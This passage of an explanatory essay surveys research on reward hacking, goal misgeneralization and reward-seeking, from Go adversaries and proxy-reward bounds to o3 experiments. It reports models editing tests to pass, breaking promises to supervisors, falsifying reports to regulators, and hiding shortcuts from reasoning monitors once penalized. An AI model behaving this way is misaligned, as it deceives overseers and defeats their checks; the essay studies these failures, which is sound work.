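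It is harder to show that a policy succeeds more often than its operators. *ROVE* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned to erase a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. When the robot was about to fail, an operator in a motion-capture suit took over and finished the task. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the hands back while adjusting to the robot's position. A policy that simply copied their corrections did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on the original demonstrations.

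The researchers instead trained a second model to estimate how well each situation was likely to turn out. They penalized failures and the operators' initial fumbling, and gave good recoveries extra weight. The robot then learned to favor actions with a high estimated advantage. Over three rounds, its success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster. This is good evidence that selecting among the operators' actions works better than copying all of them. But the figures compare the robot with its own earlier versions, so they don't show that it became more successful than its operators.

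### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In Go, nobody has to infer the reward, and the best programs are far stronger than any human, but they can still lose badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading open-source program, at settings where KataGo is superhuman. The attacker learned by playing many games against a fixed copy of KataGo, with a reward for winning.

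The adversary won without playing Go well. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond until it was too late to save its stones. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

Programs like KataGo learn mainly from games against themselves, where both sides have the same blind spot and neither tries to exploit it. Suppose positions that expose it decide one ordinary game in 10,000. Losing all those games would lower the program's win rate by only 0.01 percentage points, so the weakness would have little effect on training or on a normal rating. But an opponent who can steer the game into such positions makes them common. In the lemma, the advantages stay the same but the frequency of each state changes, which turns a large average gain into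 a loss.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses: a version of KataGo trained on hand-built examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the attacks researchers already knew, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring, so the defended programs had learned to handle particular versions of the trap but not to judge surrounded rings in general.

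## How a flawed reward turns gains into losses

In most tasks, unlike Go, engineers can only reward something that usually accompanies success, and training may lead the policy to behavior that earns the reward without succeeding at the task.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as doing worse than the base policy. The base policy is the threshold because the engineers could have kept using it. The definition also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward across the situations the base policy encounters and the actions it takes in them. This excludes rewards that never made sense, such as a reward for crashing in a task that calls for safe driving.

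One of their examples is a simulated highway where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward rises as total commuting time falls, and the proxy reward is average speed. When the self-driving cars behave like human drivers, the two rewards rise and fall together. But cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway then moved freely, which raised the average even though the cars on the ramps stood still and never finished their trips. The true reward fell from −2,280 for the base policy to −57,380.

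A toy version shows how closely such a proxy can correlate with the true reward before a policy is trained on it. Suppose free-flowing traffic scores +1 on both rewards and a jam scores −1 on both. A blocked ramp scores +2 on the proxy and −10 on the true reward. With human drivers, traffic flows freely 49.9% of the time, jams 50% of the time, and the ramp is blocked the remaining 0.1%. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.93. Yet the policy with the highest possible proxy reward blocks the ramp all the time and gets the lowest possible true reward.

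The correlation depends on the base policy as well as the reward, so a reward that works with one policy can fail with another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated running robot together with a model of its reward, then froze the reward model and used it to train new robots from scratch. When the first robot trained more between rounds of feedback, it ran better, but the new robots ran worse. The researchers suspect that the feedback then covered mostly good running, so the reward model got little training on how an untrained robot moves.

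### A guarantee that weakens with distance

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much a new policy improves on the base policy:

$$G\;\ge\;\frac{g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{r}$$

- $G$ is the true gain. Take the average true reward per step that the new policy earns, with later steps counting for less, and subtract the base policy's average. Then divide by the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy.
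- $g$ is the proxy gain, calculated in the same way from the proxy reward. Dividing by the standard deviations puts both gains on the same scale.
- $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy.
- $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) is the distance between the policies. It compares how often each one is in each state and takes each action there. For each thing the new policy does, take the number of times more often it does it than the base policy, subtract one, and average the results over the new policy's behavior.

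The guaranteed improvement is therefore the proxy gain minus a penalty for distance, all divided by $r$. The table applies the formula to the toy highway. The last two columns are in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Policy | Free flow | Jam | Blocked ramp | Average proxy reward | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 49.9% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
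| Fewer jams | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.64 | +0.55 | +0.77 |
| Some blocking | 85% | 5% | 10% | 1.00 | 10.5 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Constant blocking | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 999 | −10.1 | −9.5 |

For the policy with fewer jams, the proxy gain is 0.80 and the penalty is 0.36 × √0.64, or about 0.29. Dividing the difference by 0.93 gives a guaranteed improvement of 0.55. The policy with some blocking has a higher proxy reward, but it blocks the ramp 100 times as often as human drivers. Its penalty is 1.17, more than its proxy gain, so improvement is no longer guaranteed, and the policy is in fact worse than human driving.

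The proof standardizes both rewards and subtracts $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$. A new policy can raise that mean by at most the standard deviation, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond this amount must come from the true reward.

A weaker correlation lowers the largest improvement the bound can guarantee, despite the $1/r$ factor. The proxy gain can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the guaranteed improvement is at most $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This multiplier is 0.68 when the correlation is 0.93 and 0.15 when it is 0.3.

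A negative guarantee doesn't prove that a policy got worse. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a policy improves on both rewards but the guarantee can't rise above zero. If the new policy does something the base policy never did, $\chi^2$ is infinite, so the formula can't show whether a new skill is an improvement.

Using the formula also requires estimating $r$, which takes true scores for a sample of the base policy's behavior. That sample can miss rare failures. On the toy highway, a random sample of 500 moments has about a 61% chance of containing no blocked ramp. The two rewards would then match perfectly in the sample, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and the penalty for distance would be zero.

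### Why the states matter as well as the actions

Reward training for chatbots usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The standard penalty uses KL divergence to compare the probabilities that the trained and base policies give to each action. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often the policies reach each state, because small changes in action can add up.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes care, a policy decides how much insulin to give, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. At every step, the new policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy would have in the same situation, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no measure based on actions alone can support a guarantee like theirs. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two ways of measuring distance give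 the same result, since its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The results can differ once the chatbot holds a long conversation or uses tools.

The formula for the penalty also matters. If the new policy produces an output 10,000 times as often as the base policy, the penalty for that output is about 9 under KL divergence (the natural logarithm of 10,000) and 9,999 under chi-squared. Chi-squared therefore discourages outputs that the base policy would almost never produce much more strongly than KL does.

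Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five settings, including traffic and insulin. In the third, a policy set lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, with a proxy reward that ignored political costs. In the fourth, a chatbot trained on a small reward model while a larger one supplied the "true" reward. In the fifth, a robot watered tomatoes but could also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that made every plant appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs for the best version of each kind of penalty.

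| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty including states | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

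Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than its base policy. Penalties that included states did better than penalties on actions in all four settings where the two differ. In the pandemic setting, though, even the best penalized policy gained far less than one trained on the true reward, so staying near the base policy prevented a large loss but also most of the possible improvement. The researchers also chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a team with only the proxy couldn't do. They didn't train a chatbot on the larger reward model because they found that a policy could hack it too.

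### Training against the worst plausible reward

A proxy with a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with many true rewards, some much less favorable to a given policy than others. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the least favorable one. For any policy, they can calculate that worst reward directly. With $g$ again as the proxy gain, the true gain $G$ is at least

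$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

The new term $g^2$ makes the limit tighter because part of the policy's distance from the base policy produced the proxy gain, and that part can't also count against the policy. On the toy highway, the guarantee for the policy with fewer jams rises from 0.55 to 0.73, close to the actual gain of 0.77. But for a positive proxy gain, both formulas reach zero at the same point, where $g=\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The newer formula guarantees a larger improvement where the older one already guaranteed some, but it doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policies.

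In experiments on the same five settings, the new method had the best worst-case results, as expected since it optimizes worst-case reward, and stayed competitive on the true reward. Liu and colleagues also found a practical weakness in the earlier method, which estimates $\chi^2$ with a neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' behavior. That network had trained too little, so the policy could still visit situations the base policy never reached. Training the network longer reduced those visits.

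A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and braking. It produces readable weights that indicate which features a policy neglects. The variant lost much of its advantage when the true reward included a feature the researchers had left out, and a team with a flawed proxy may well have made the same omission. There is also no principled way yet to choose $r$ when the true reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

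### The rise and fall of quality

Researchers had seen true quality rise and then fall well before these guarantees existed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarize Reddit posts by imitating summaries the posters had written. They then trained the models further on a reward model that predicted which of two summaries a labeler would prefer. Labelers preferred the smaller reward-trained model's summaries to the posters' 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated the posters. The larger reward-trained model won about 65% of comparisons with the posters' summaries, even after a correction for its longer summaries, so by the labelers' standard it had surpassed the people it first imitated.

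The team also optimized policies against an earlier version of the reward model, letting them move different distances from the base policy. The summaries improved with a little optimization but got worse with more, until the model's predicted preferences were negatively correlated with people's actual preferences. The reward model had some known faults, such as undervaluing edits that improved a summary by shortening it. It chose the improved version about 65% of the time, while people chose it 76% of the time.

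Stiennon and colleagues found a similar problem with ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE matched the labelers' choices about 57% of the time for pairs of summaries from the imitating models. For the reward-trained models, which had surpassed the reference summaries, it matched about 50% of the time, the level of chance, so overlap with the references was no longer informative about those models.

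Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole rise and fall. Enough human judgments would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of the humans, and smaller proxy models learned from its choices. The researchers then optimized against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$, draws $n$ answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gold score followed these curves:

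$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ determines the early gains and $\beta$ determines how fast they diminish. Each method has its own values for both. The base policy scores zero, and the score peaks where the slope is zero, at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning.

Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-$n$. Quality peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$, which takes about 1,400 answers per question, and returns to zero at $d=5$. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$ for reinforcement learning, quality peaks at about 1.8 when $d=4.5$ and returns to zero at $d=12.2$. Between 4.5 and 12.2, further training makes the policy worse, though still better than the base policy. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the training counts as reward hacking only beyond 12.2. A team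 that compares only the final policy with the base policy could therefore miss a large loss since the peak.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. If true scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and the proxy adds independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.25, on average 80% of any gain on the proxy is real, and true quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model will keep rewarding length after length stops helping.

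One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by the proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. So the gold model was also an imperfect judge, and the curves measure loss only by its standards. They don't measure the further gap between what raters approve and what people want, including cases where a policy misleads its raters.

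Larger reward models and more comparisons to train them on reduced the loss. A larger policy gained less from training, but its quality peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting policy as a smaller one's. The usual KL penalty gave the same gold score as stopping training early at the same distance, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) confirmed the shape of the reinforcement learning curve for methods that adjust a policy directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge of quality, the same formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality. The view of distance has changed since 2022, because Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee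 depends on a different measure of it from the one in Gao and colleagues' curves.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

In *AdaptEvo*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to decide whether social media posts broke a platform's rules. The standard training rewarded the model for matching a quality reviewer's label, with partial credit if it identified a violation but chose the wrong kind. They tested the model on posts from the same period as the training data and on later posts, after the rules had changed.

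The average reward rose from 0.614 early in training to 0.624 late in training, but accuracy on the later posts ended lower than it began. The base model chose the exact label for 53.3% of these posts, the model after 10 training steps for 54.5%, and the model after 60 steps for 51.9%. On posts from the training period, the final model was slightly more accurate than the base model, at 54.4% against 53.9%. The reward therefore still reflected progress on familiar cases while performance under the new rules declined.

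Training only on the cases with the best-supported labels didn't prevent this. The reward rose from 0.711 to 0.755, while accuracy on later posts fell from 55.1% after 10 steps to 52.9% after 60. The researchers' method gave less weight to doubtful labels and more to a second AI model's assessment of the reasoning. Its accuracy ended at 55.2%, above the base model's.

But rewarding the reasoning has its own risks. In two other runs, the average score for reasoning approached its maximum of 1 while the reward for matching the labels fell from 0.57 to 0.46 in one run and from 0.62 to 0.46 in the other. Wan and colleagues consider this consistent with reward hacking. A third run improved on both scores.

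All these accuracies measure agreement with labels, and the four reviewers of each training case disagreed in 21% of cases. On the simpler question of whether a post broke any rule, agreement on the later posts fell from 65.9% for the base model to 65.2% for the trained model. By the earlier arithmetic for yes-or-no labels, true accuracy would still have risen if the share of cases where the model answered correctly but the label was wrong was at least 0.4 percentage points higher for the trained model than for the base model. That seems unlikely for a model rewarded for matching labels, but only rechecking the disputed posts could rule it out. Each result also comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may be partly chance.

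### Large changes, good and bad

A policy's distance from the base policy measures how much it has changed, for better or worse. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move a long way without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, and that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behavior substantially. Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries from best-of-$n$ and from reinforcement learning were about equally good at the same average reward, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the base policy. An alarm set between those two distances would have flagged only the reinforcement learning policy.

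When a base policy and a reward model disagree about an answer, either one can be wrong. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi et al., 2025) examines answers to which a base policy gave low probability but a reward model gave high scores. One discouraged a user from further violence and scored 3.48. Another explained how to hide the disposal of toxic chemicals and scored 3.91, apparently because the reward model had never learned about environmental harm. Raising the probability of the first answer would improve the policy, while raising that of the second would make it worse. The paper proposes having people review such conflicts.

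A rising training reward is just as ambiguous, because it can rise both while the true objective improves and after it starts to decline. Combined with the distance from the base policy and a trustworthy estimate of $r$, a rising reward can sometimes guarantee an improvement close to the base policy. Further away, someone has to measure the true objective on the new policy's own behavior. Measuring at several points during training is worthwhile, since later training may have made the best policy worse. These measurements are needed even when the reward is correct, because a policy can learn a different goal from the one rewarded.

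## How a policy can learn a different goal from the one rewarded

Even if every reward in training was correct, a policy can learn a goal that the engineers did not intend, because more than one goal may have earned those rewards. This is called goal misgeneralization when the policy keeps its skill in new situations but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. An engineer could check the whole training record and find nothing to correct, unlike in reward hacking, where the reward itself favors the bad behavior.

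The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the character started at the left and the coin was always at the right-hand end. Only the coin earned a reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as well as before.

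Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. An agent that died or got stuck may have lacked skill, while one that reached the end without the coin could finish the level but had learned a different goal. The second failure became less common as the researchers randomized the coin's position in a larger share of the training levels. In those levels, running to the end no longer guaranteed a reward, so training could favor agents that went for the coin.

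A policy that learns from labels can make the same mistake. In 2018 Zech and colleagues described a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray. Knowing the hospital helps predict who has pneumonia when one hospital treats more of the sick patients, but it is little help elsewhere. The Go programs that fell into the ring trap had a different problem, because they still played to win but misjudged the position.

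### When two goals earn the same reward

If two goals earn the same reward, the starting point of training can determine which one the policy ends up with. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy $i$ produces a share $w_i$ of the answers. Training for reward changes only the shares. In their idealized model, the logarithm of each policy's weight, $\eta_i$, changes at the rate

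$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Here $r_i$ is policy $i$'s average reward on the training tasks and $\bar r$ is the average for the whole mixture. Policies that earn less than the best one eventually disappear. If two policies tie for the best reward $r^*$, the gap between their log-weights changes at the rate $(w_1 - w_2)(r^* - \bar r)$. If the first has the larger weight, the gap grows as long as some worse policy remains.

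Suppose an untrained CoinRun agent runs right in 30% of attempts, goes for the coin in 20% and wanders in the other 50%. In training, the first two behaviors always get the coin and wandering never does. According to the formula, by the time training has reduced wandering to 1%, the agent runs right in 82% of attempts and goes for the coin in 17%. Running right comes to dominate because it was more common at the start, even though the reward never favors it over going for the coin.

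Barzdukas and colleagues also trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to show this kind of selection. They wrote sample answers for two characters, Alice and Bob, to multiple-choice science questions labeled either A or B. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the reverse. After training on equal numbers of answers from each character, the model began about half its answers with "I am Alice" and half with "I am Bob".

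The researchers then rewarded the model only for correct answers to questions with label A. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions with label A and fell from 40% to zero on questions with label B, although the questions were the same. When they trained on label B instead, the model became Bob and the result was the opposite. The original model had scored 65%, so the model had not lost the ability to answer.

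The same thing happened with larger models, and in a version where the two policies differed in the language of their reasoning instead of their names. In another version, where the tasks had dates, training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model on those but left it underperforming on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve it on 2027 tasks, so a team that kept retraining such a model on its latest failures would still see it underperform on the next year's tasks.

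The researchers planted the bad behavior themselves, so these experiments can't show how often it arises naturally. They do show that correct rewards on one set of tasks can leave the behavior in place on another set, or make it universal there.

### Inputs that separate the goals

To find out which goal a policy has learned, a team can list the goals that fit the training record, look for inputs where those goals would lead to different actions, and see which action the policy takes. Moving the coin in CoinRun was one such test.

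Suppose engineers train a policy to read X-rays and reward it when a radiologist approves its report. They use only X-rays on which a CT scan has confirmed the radiologist's reading, so every reward is correct. These rewards fit two goals equally well, reporting what is broken and reporting what the radiologist will approve. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pair using terms from earlier work. A "direct translator" reports what the model has represented, while a "human simulator" gives the answer that a person with incomplete evidence would reach.

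| New X-ray | If the goal is to report what is broken | If the goal is the radiologist's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Clear fracture | Report it | Report it |
| Faint fracture that the radiologist usually misses | Report it | Leave it out |
| Harmless extra bone that the radiologist usually takes for a fracture | Leave it out | Report a fracture |
| Clear fracture, but nobody will score the report | Report it | No particular answer |

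Clear fractures can't show which goal the policy learned, however many the team tests. Faint fractures and extra bones can help, but a policy that leaves out a faint fracture may not have detected it, and one that reports an extra bone as a fracture may have made the radiologist's mistake independently. The team can check by keeping the X-ray the same and changing the grader. If the policy reports the faint fracture once it has learned that a more careful radiologist will score it, it could detect the fracture all along.

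The list of goals may also be incomplete. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that seeking reward is one of a family of motives that fit training about equally well. A model that wanted to avoid modification, for instance, would also try to satisfy its grader, but only while the grader's scores could lead to modification. Testing in a wide range of environments helps. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put agents from more than 100 training sequences into more than 250 unfamiliar environments to study which goals the agents carried over.

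### Teaching a model what its grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of changing the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, to language models. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as if the grader's preferences were real. They did this instead of describing the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the description or recognize a test. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how AI models behaved, so the model had no behavior to imitate.

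Changing the grader's preference alone left the result ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore gave the grader and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, opposite preferences. They trained two copies of each model, with the preferences reversed in the second. For a style $f$, a grader $G$ and another party $D$,

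$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G\text{ wants }f,\ D\text{ doesn't}) - \text{rate}_f(D\text{ wants }f,\ G\text{ doesn't})$$

If a model uses single quotation marks in 70% of programs when only the grader rewards them, and in 30% when only users want them, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored both would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users' preferences would have a negative gap.

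The researchers first tested the method on models whose goal they knew, three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it showed the user-pleasing model slightly favoring the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way and the new training had not fully taken hold. The researchers also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. The average grader gap for one coding style was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

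The main subject was o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers compared four versions from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's preferred style more strongly than earlier ones, whichever party wanted a different style. When two parties other than the grader conflicted, the model's preference for one over the other changed comparatively little, so later versions had become more responsive to the grader in particular. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

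Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
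|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it saw the documents, so the documents mostly affected the other copy. That copy largely stopped breaking promises after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that the company's leadership preferred a finished task. On a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, the difference was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

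This is good evidence that the late version's honesty on these tests depended on the grader, but weaker evidence about how that dependence arose. Nobody has established that every reward in the o3 run was correct, and the results with the cheating models suggest that a flawed reward can strengthen reward-seeking. The trend may therefore reflect both goal misgeneralization and faulty rewards.

The evidence also comes from one training run of one family of models, tested mostly on short programming tasks. The document training may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and on some tasks the models seldom recalled what they had learned. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, so they warn that finding no effect in a new model might only mean that the setup was poor.

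*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) was the first attempt to repeat the o3 study on another model. It compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the increase seen in o3. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, or the method may need more adjustment for that model. Either way, we can't yet treat that increase as a general result of reinforcement learning.

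### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a theoretical reason to expect the effect in some kinds of training. The paper models mathematically why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

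A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps to explain the prediction. The policy makes several attempts at each task, and training reinforces each one according to its advantage, which here means how far its reward is above the average for the group. If a behavior appears in a share $\pi$ of attempts and has an average advantage $\bar A$, each batch of training increases the logarithm of its weight by

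$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar A$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training setup. The report's researchers found that a behavior's frequency before reward training, combined with its advantage, predicted its later course better than frequency alone.

Suppose a policy has a separate trick for each kind of task and uses it in 10% of attempts at that kind. In 1% of attempts at any task, it works out what the grader rewards and does that. Both approaches have the same advantage. If all the training is on one kind of task, the trick is used ten times as often as the grader strategy, so it is reinforced ten times as fast. If the same number of attempts is spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick appears in only 0.1% of all attempts. The grader strategy still appears in 1%, so it is reinforced ten times as fast as any one trick.

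The two strategies break even at 10 kinds of task, or at 100 if the grader strategy starts at 0.1% instead of 1%. *Physics of RL* describes a similar trade-off in a separate toy model, where reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate if training is varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when reward-seeking's starting frequency and the variety of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

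The same reasoning applies to arithmetic and to reading instructions carefully, which also help across many tasks but don't involve trying to please a grader. Training on varied tasks therefore doesn't favor reward-seeking over every alternative. The outcome depends on how common each general strategy is at the start and how much reward it earns.

In CoinRun, varying the coin's position during training fixed the problem, because it separated the two goals and rewarded the intended one. More variety may not fix a policy that has learned to seek the grader's approval, because approval earns the reward in every training task. As long as the policy predicts the grader correctly, training does not push it to change.

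Harris and colleagues tried to use a model's responsiveness to its judge. They trained a small language model to check sums, with a reward function that often rewarded agreeing with wrong answers, and each prompt stated how easily the judge would be swayed. They then tested the model with a description of a judge who couldn't be swayed. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. But models from three of the nine training runs still tended to agree with wrong answers, and the method relies on the model responding to a description of a judge that wasn't used in training.

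A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself, if it tends to appear in answers that do. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology:

$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

A training step at time $t$ changes the average level of a trait, $T_t$, by the covariance between $s$, how strongly each answer shows the trait, and $\omega_t$, the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. If 20% of a model's answers mention the grader and one step multiplies their probability by 1.2 on average, the probability of the other answers must be multiplied by 0.95 on average to keep the total at 100%. The covariance is then 0.04, so the share of answers that mention the grader rises to 24%, whether or not the mention contributed to the reward.

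In the paper's simulations, the researchers changed how the trait was distributed among the answers but kept the rewards the same. The reward curve was the same each time even though the trait's course varied, so no one could have told from that curve which trait was spreading.

### Whether written reasoning can settle the matter

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes mentions the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark's team, gives an example in which a late version of o3 had to produce a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Such a match between reasoning and action is strong evidence of why the model gave that answer, though the researchers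 picked the example by hand.

The absence of such reasoning is much weaker evidence. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they took such actions without reasoning about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the internal activations of its model Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

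Reasoning can also reveal a problem that the action hides. One model in the study followed the users' preference over the grader's, but its stated reason was that graders would reward siding with users. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and avoided it. Someone who saw only the answers would have counted both as evidence against reward-seeking.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a run in which engineers penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A team that relied on the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, although much of the behavior had only become harder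 to detect. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects during training can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. Their alternative confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, removing those parameters could also prevent cheating that the monitors had missed.

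Even reasoning that was never penalized needs to be checked against behavior. A model may mention the grader and then do what it would have done anyway, and the written steps often don't correspond clearly to the final action. Reversing what the model has learned about the grader's preference tests whether the mention mattered. If the answer changes with the preference, the model was probably following it. If it doesn't, the mention probably had little effect.

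## Judging the disputed cases again

When a policy disagrees with a label, a better judge, such as a senior specialist, a panel of doctors or a more accurate test, can re-examine the case and decide which answer is right. This is called adjudication. One method is to send every disputed case to the judge, correct the labels that turn out to be wrong, and score the policy again. Medical laboratories have done this since at least 1984, usually because a new test for an infection seemed likely to be better than the old one, and they call it discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. In the late 1990s, statisticians began to point out that it can raise a new test's scores but can't lower them.

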